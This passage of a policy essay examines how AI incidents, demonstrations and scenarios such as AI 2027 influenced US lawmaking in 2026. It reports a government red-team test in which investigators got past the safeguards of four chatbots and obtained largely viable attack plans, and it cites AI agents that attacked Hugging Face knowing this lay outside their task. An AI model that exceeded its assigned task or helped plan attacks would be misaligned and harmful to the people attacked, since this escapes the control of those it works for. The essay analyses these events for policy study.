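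The table probably overstates the role of events. A senator who wants support will cite something voters have heard of, and very few voters have heard of RAND's exercises. Congressional staff and British civil servants may also have used scenarios without leaving a public record.

The timing is also hard to explain if harm alone moves agendas. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, but Sanger and Volz report that until early September many lawmakers thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. The reaction came after Coxon resigned, and his warning was about harm that had not happened. One explanation is that an insider's fear is more persuasive than a break-in at a company most people don't know. Another is that Congress is usually away in August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, the same week as the resignation. The reaction may also have depended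 on both events, since Coxon's warning was easier to believe after a thousand agents had attacked a company. One sequence of events isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

An incident can add to the pressure on lawmakers without involving AI. At a panel on 2 December, Moira Bergin, who directs the Democratic staff of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, spoke about recent failures at banks and Microsoft and a nationwide halt to flights. MeriTalk reports her view that members felt they had to respond "whatever the cause". The transportation secretary told senators the same day that a badly configured router had stopped the flights. The remedies Bergin mentioned, reversing cuts to federal agencies and hiring cybersecurity staff faster, would help against router faults as well as hackers, but a law restricting AI models would not address the cause of the halt.

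The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists their leading proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of the most advanced models, mandatory incident reporting, and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also want companies to keep a working "kill switch". In early December there was no consensus on which of these a final bill should include, or on whether federal rules should override state ones, the question that had held up the oil spill law. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but Trump still opposes most restrictions. The incidents of 2026 have drawn a great deal of attention from policymakers but have not yet led to a new federal statute.

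### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a third kind of evidence, between an imagined harm and a real one. Someone shows, without causing damage, that a dangerous thing can be done. Two demonstrations affected American policy in 2026.

Anthropic's Mythos is a model that can find weaknesses in software by itself. In April, after a White House briefing on what such models could do, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that cyberattacks might disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Mint's *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that the briefing contributed to his alarm and that the White House then asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Some officials thought this was an overreaction. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, complained that people were treating Mythos like "some existential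 threat".

An executive order followed in early June. Its stated policy includes hardening government and private computer systems against outside threats (Federal Register, 2026). The order also set up a voluntary system in which companies submit new models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz note that open-source models are exempt, so the order does not address dangerous models that anyone can download.

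This episode is the best evidence in 2026 that governments can act before harm occurs. Vance's scenario of failing water plants was imaginary, but the model really could find weaknesses, which probably made the scenario easier to take seriously. Still, the White House settled for voluntary measures that put little burden on the companies.

For the second demonstration, the Government Accountability Office tested four widely used chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) in spring 2026 at the request of Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire. Investigators tried to get two of them, chosen at random, to help plan an attack meant to kill many people, and the other two to help plan one meant to cause economic damage. The developers did not know about the tests. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes the work as a departure from the office's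 usual reviews of government programmes.

Safeguards in all four chatbots activated at some point, but the investigators got around them every time. Within 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had supplied information that could help an attacker. The office consulted experts and judged the resulting plans "largely viable". It did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot had produced which answers.

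Google and OpenAI objected that the office had tested older models. OpenAI had given its newer GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer answers, according to IBTimes UK, but nobody outside the company had checked this. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators anything that an ordinary internet search would not. The office agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said this was outside the scope of its work. It also accepted that it had run too few tests to compare the chatbots, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

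How many tests are needed depends on the claim. One success is enough to prove that a determined person can get past the safeguards. Showing how often this happens, or how much it increases the danger, takes many more tests and a comparison group that uses only a search engine. The objection about older models is fair, but it would apply to almost any careful government test, because companies release new models every few months and an audit takes longer than that. The office could address it by repeating a small set of tests on each major release.

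Anthropic's objection is the most serious, because the investigators contributed a good deal to the plans, combining the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. Some of the answers contained errors, such as an inaccurate map. The test therefore shows what trained investigators could do with a chatbot's help, which may be much more than an untrained person could.

The office dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November. That day Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, said the threat was "no longer theoretical". She promised that one of the committee's first hearings would cover AI's risks to homeland security and infrastructure. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* credits the report with prompting her plans. The report surely helped, but she had asked for the test because she was already worried, and after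 the summer's attacks a new chair would very likely have held hearings on AI anyway.

A demonstration has a clear advantage over a scenario because opponents have to dispute facts. The companies argued about model versions and sources, which further tests can settle. Nobody can rerun "Take-Off", the British government's scenario of a hidden, misaligned system. But demonstrations are better suited to dangers that investigators can test now. The chatbot test was about people misusing AI, and it could not have shown whether a future system would escape human control.

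### AI 2027 and its readers in government

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent privately produced scenario of advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting at OpenAI and left in 2024, partly because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He and four co-writers published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It draws on trends, war games and expert comments. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again.

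*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading AI project slows down and one in which it keeps racing. Unlike the British officials who wrote "Take-Off", Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, which makes *AI 2027* partly a forecast. Many readers took the date in the title as firmer than intended, so the writers added a clarifying note in November 2025. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

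Vance is the clearest documented reader in government. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast (Kokotajlo). Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance answered "I don't know". He worried that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if America paused and China did not, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

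*AI 2027* had clearly reached Vice President Vance, but it is hard to find a decision that resulted from it. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, which was mainly about removing obstacles to American companies. A race with China is central to the plot of *AI 2027*, so Vance may have concluded that the United States must win it, which is not the lesson its writers wanted. He may equally have believed this already. His alarm about Mythos came eleven months after the interview, and the published account attributes it partly to a briefing about a real model. The scenario may have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, but this is a guess.

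Kokotajlo testified to Congress at the hearing on 30 September 2026. His spoken statement, published afterwards in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), never mentions *AI 2027*. He based his argument on the Hugging Face attack instead. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned task and carried it out anyway, and he feared that far more capable systems might do the same with nobody noticing until it was too late. He said that if companies automated AI research, they would have swarms hundreds of times larger. He gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

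He also made two specific requests. He asked for much more transparency, because the testing organisation METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of theirs on AI research and development, and suggested that cutting that share to, for example, 10% would slow the race significantly.

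Kokotajlo's career since 2025 resembles that of Dark Winter's designers, who had an argument ready when the anthrax letters arrived. His scenario had made him better known, and the attack gave him an example that senators could not dismiss as fiction. But senators also had other reasons to invite him, since he had worked at OpenAI and left in protest. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and Paul Ohm, a law professor, were also invited to the hearing, though neither had written a famous scenario.

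### Who has a bill ready?

AI companies have been running their own scenarios. An October 2026 Axios report, republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately working out what would happen politically after an AI catastrophe. They mostly imagine a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

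According to Axios, the companies are mainly racing to educate members of Congress. Executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to afterwards. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement does not support the claim about the exercises' political purpose, which rests on unnamed sources. Later articles by NDTV and Tom's Hardware repeat the Axios account without independently confirming it.

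The account is plausible, because politicians have only days or weeks after a disaster to show that they are acting, and writing a good law takes months. Whoever has a finished draft can therefore settle details that few people will read closely, such as who is liable, which companies are exempt and whether states may go further. The USA PATRIOT Act became law less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought without success in the 1990s.

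On 9 September 2026, two months after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote to congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", LaCasse reports. The company might sincerely want such a law, but it would also gain from one that set a single national standard and put no liability on developers. At the hearing, Hawley complained that AI companies ask for regulation but want "to write all the regulations" themselves and to be exempt from antitrust law.

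Critics of the companies have also drafted proposals. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025, ten months before the attack, to create a compulsory programme in the Energy Department for evaluating advanced AI. Hawley was still promoting it in June 2026 as a stronger version of Trump's order, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In September, California's governor signed two bills, both introduced by state legislators in 2025, on independent checks of AI models and a register of AI auditors. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

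People with very different aims now recommend preparing in advance. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026), an opinion article in The Progressive, calls for legislation "on the shelf", ready for when a political opportunity arises. It argues that the industry will fill any gap Congress leaves. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry about the opposite mistake, that a public backlash will produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres. They want the government to prepare thresholds now for when automated AI research would become too dangerous. Both arguments rely on the premise that the quality of a law passed in a hurry depends on work done earlier, and the history of the oil spill law supports this.

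But a finished draft only helps if it can become law. The Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators if every member votes, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. This favours proposals that already have support in both parties, such as a required kill switch, over a ban or a pause. The veto also gives companies a second way to benefit, since they need only persuade enough Republicans to hold out for a milder bill.

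Publishing draft bills before a crisis would reduce the advantage of whoever has one ready when it happens. If OpenAI, Hawley and Sanders each submitted a complete bill to a committee now, opponents would have time to find the exemptions, and members voting after a disaster would know whose text it was. The companies' exercises are private, so outsiders can't tell what the companies would propose.

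### Are scenarios mainly preparation for a later incident?

One defense of scenarios is that they seldom change policy by themselves but matter later, when something similar happens, because by then some officials have already thought about the problem and somebody has a plan. This would explain why *AI 2027* had little visible effect in 2025 and why its lead author testified to the Senate in 2026.

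The events of 2026 support only part of this view. Preparation mattered, since the California laws and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both existed before the Hugging Face attack. But these came from ordinary legislative work, and nothing on record connects them to a scenario or an exercise. Legislators can write bills to prepare for a disaster without imagining it in detail. A scenario should be credited only if it improved a bill or led someone to write it sooner.

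In at least one older case, fiction moved policy without any incident. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could happen. The chairman reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed the first national directive on the security of computer systems. Specialists had been warning about the problem since the 1960s. The film drew attention to it roughly as an incident might have, partly because the president saw it.

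The view has a further weakness, which is that it can be very hard to prove wrong. If a scenario changes nothing, its defenders can always say that the incident has not come yet. It needs to make claims that could fail, with a date attached. Four findings would count against it:

- A government adopts a costly measure, such as a compulsory licence for advanced AI, and cites a scenario as the reason before any related harm occurs. Scenarios would then matter more than this view allows. The White House's response to Mythos came close, but its order was voluntary and followed a briefing about a real model.
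- After a serious incident, offices that took part in exercises respond no faster and no better than similar offices that did not. Scenarios would then be poor preparation.
- Congress passes an AI law, and its main provisions come from company drafts and ordinary bills whose writers never used a scenario.
- A major AI incident occurs, many relevant scenarios are available, and policy hardly changes.

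The third could be checked fairly soon. If Congress passes an AI safety law before its next term ends in January 2029, researchers could take each main provision, such as incident reporting or a kill switch, and find the earliest public document that proposed it. They could then ask the drafters where they got the idea and request emails and memos that would support the answer. If several provisions first appeared in an exercise report or in testimony like Kokotajlo's, and the drafters had read it, the case for scenarios as preparation would be much stronger. The researchers would also have to look for rejected proposals, because scenario writers and players have asked for so many things since 2023 that some will match any law Congress passes.
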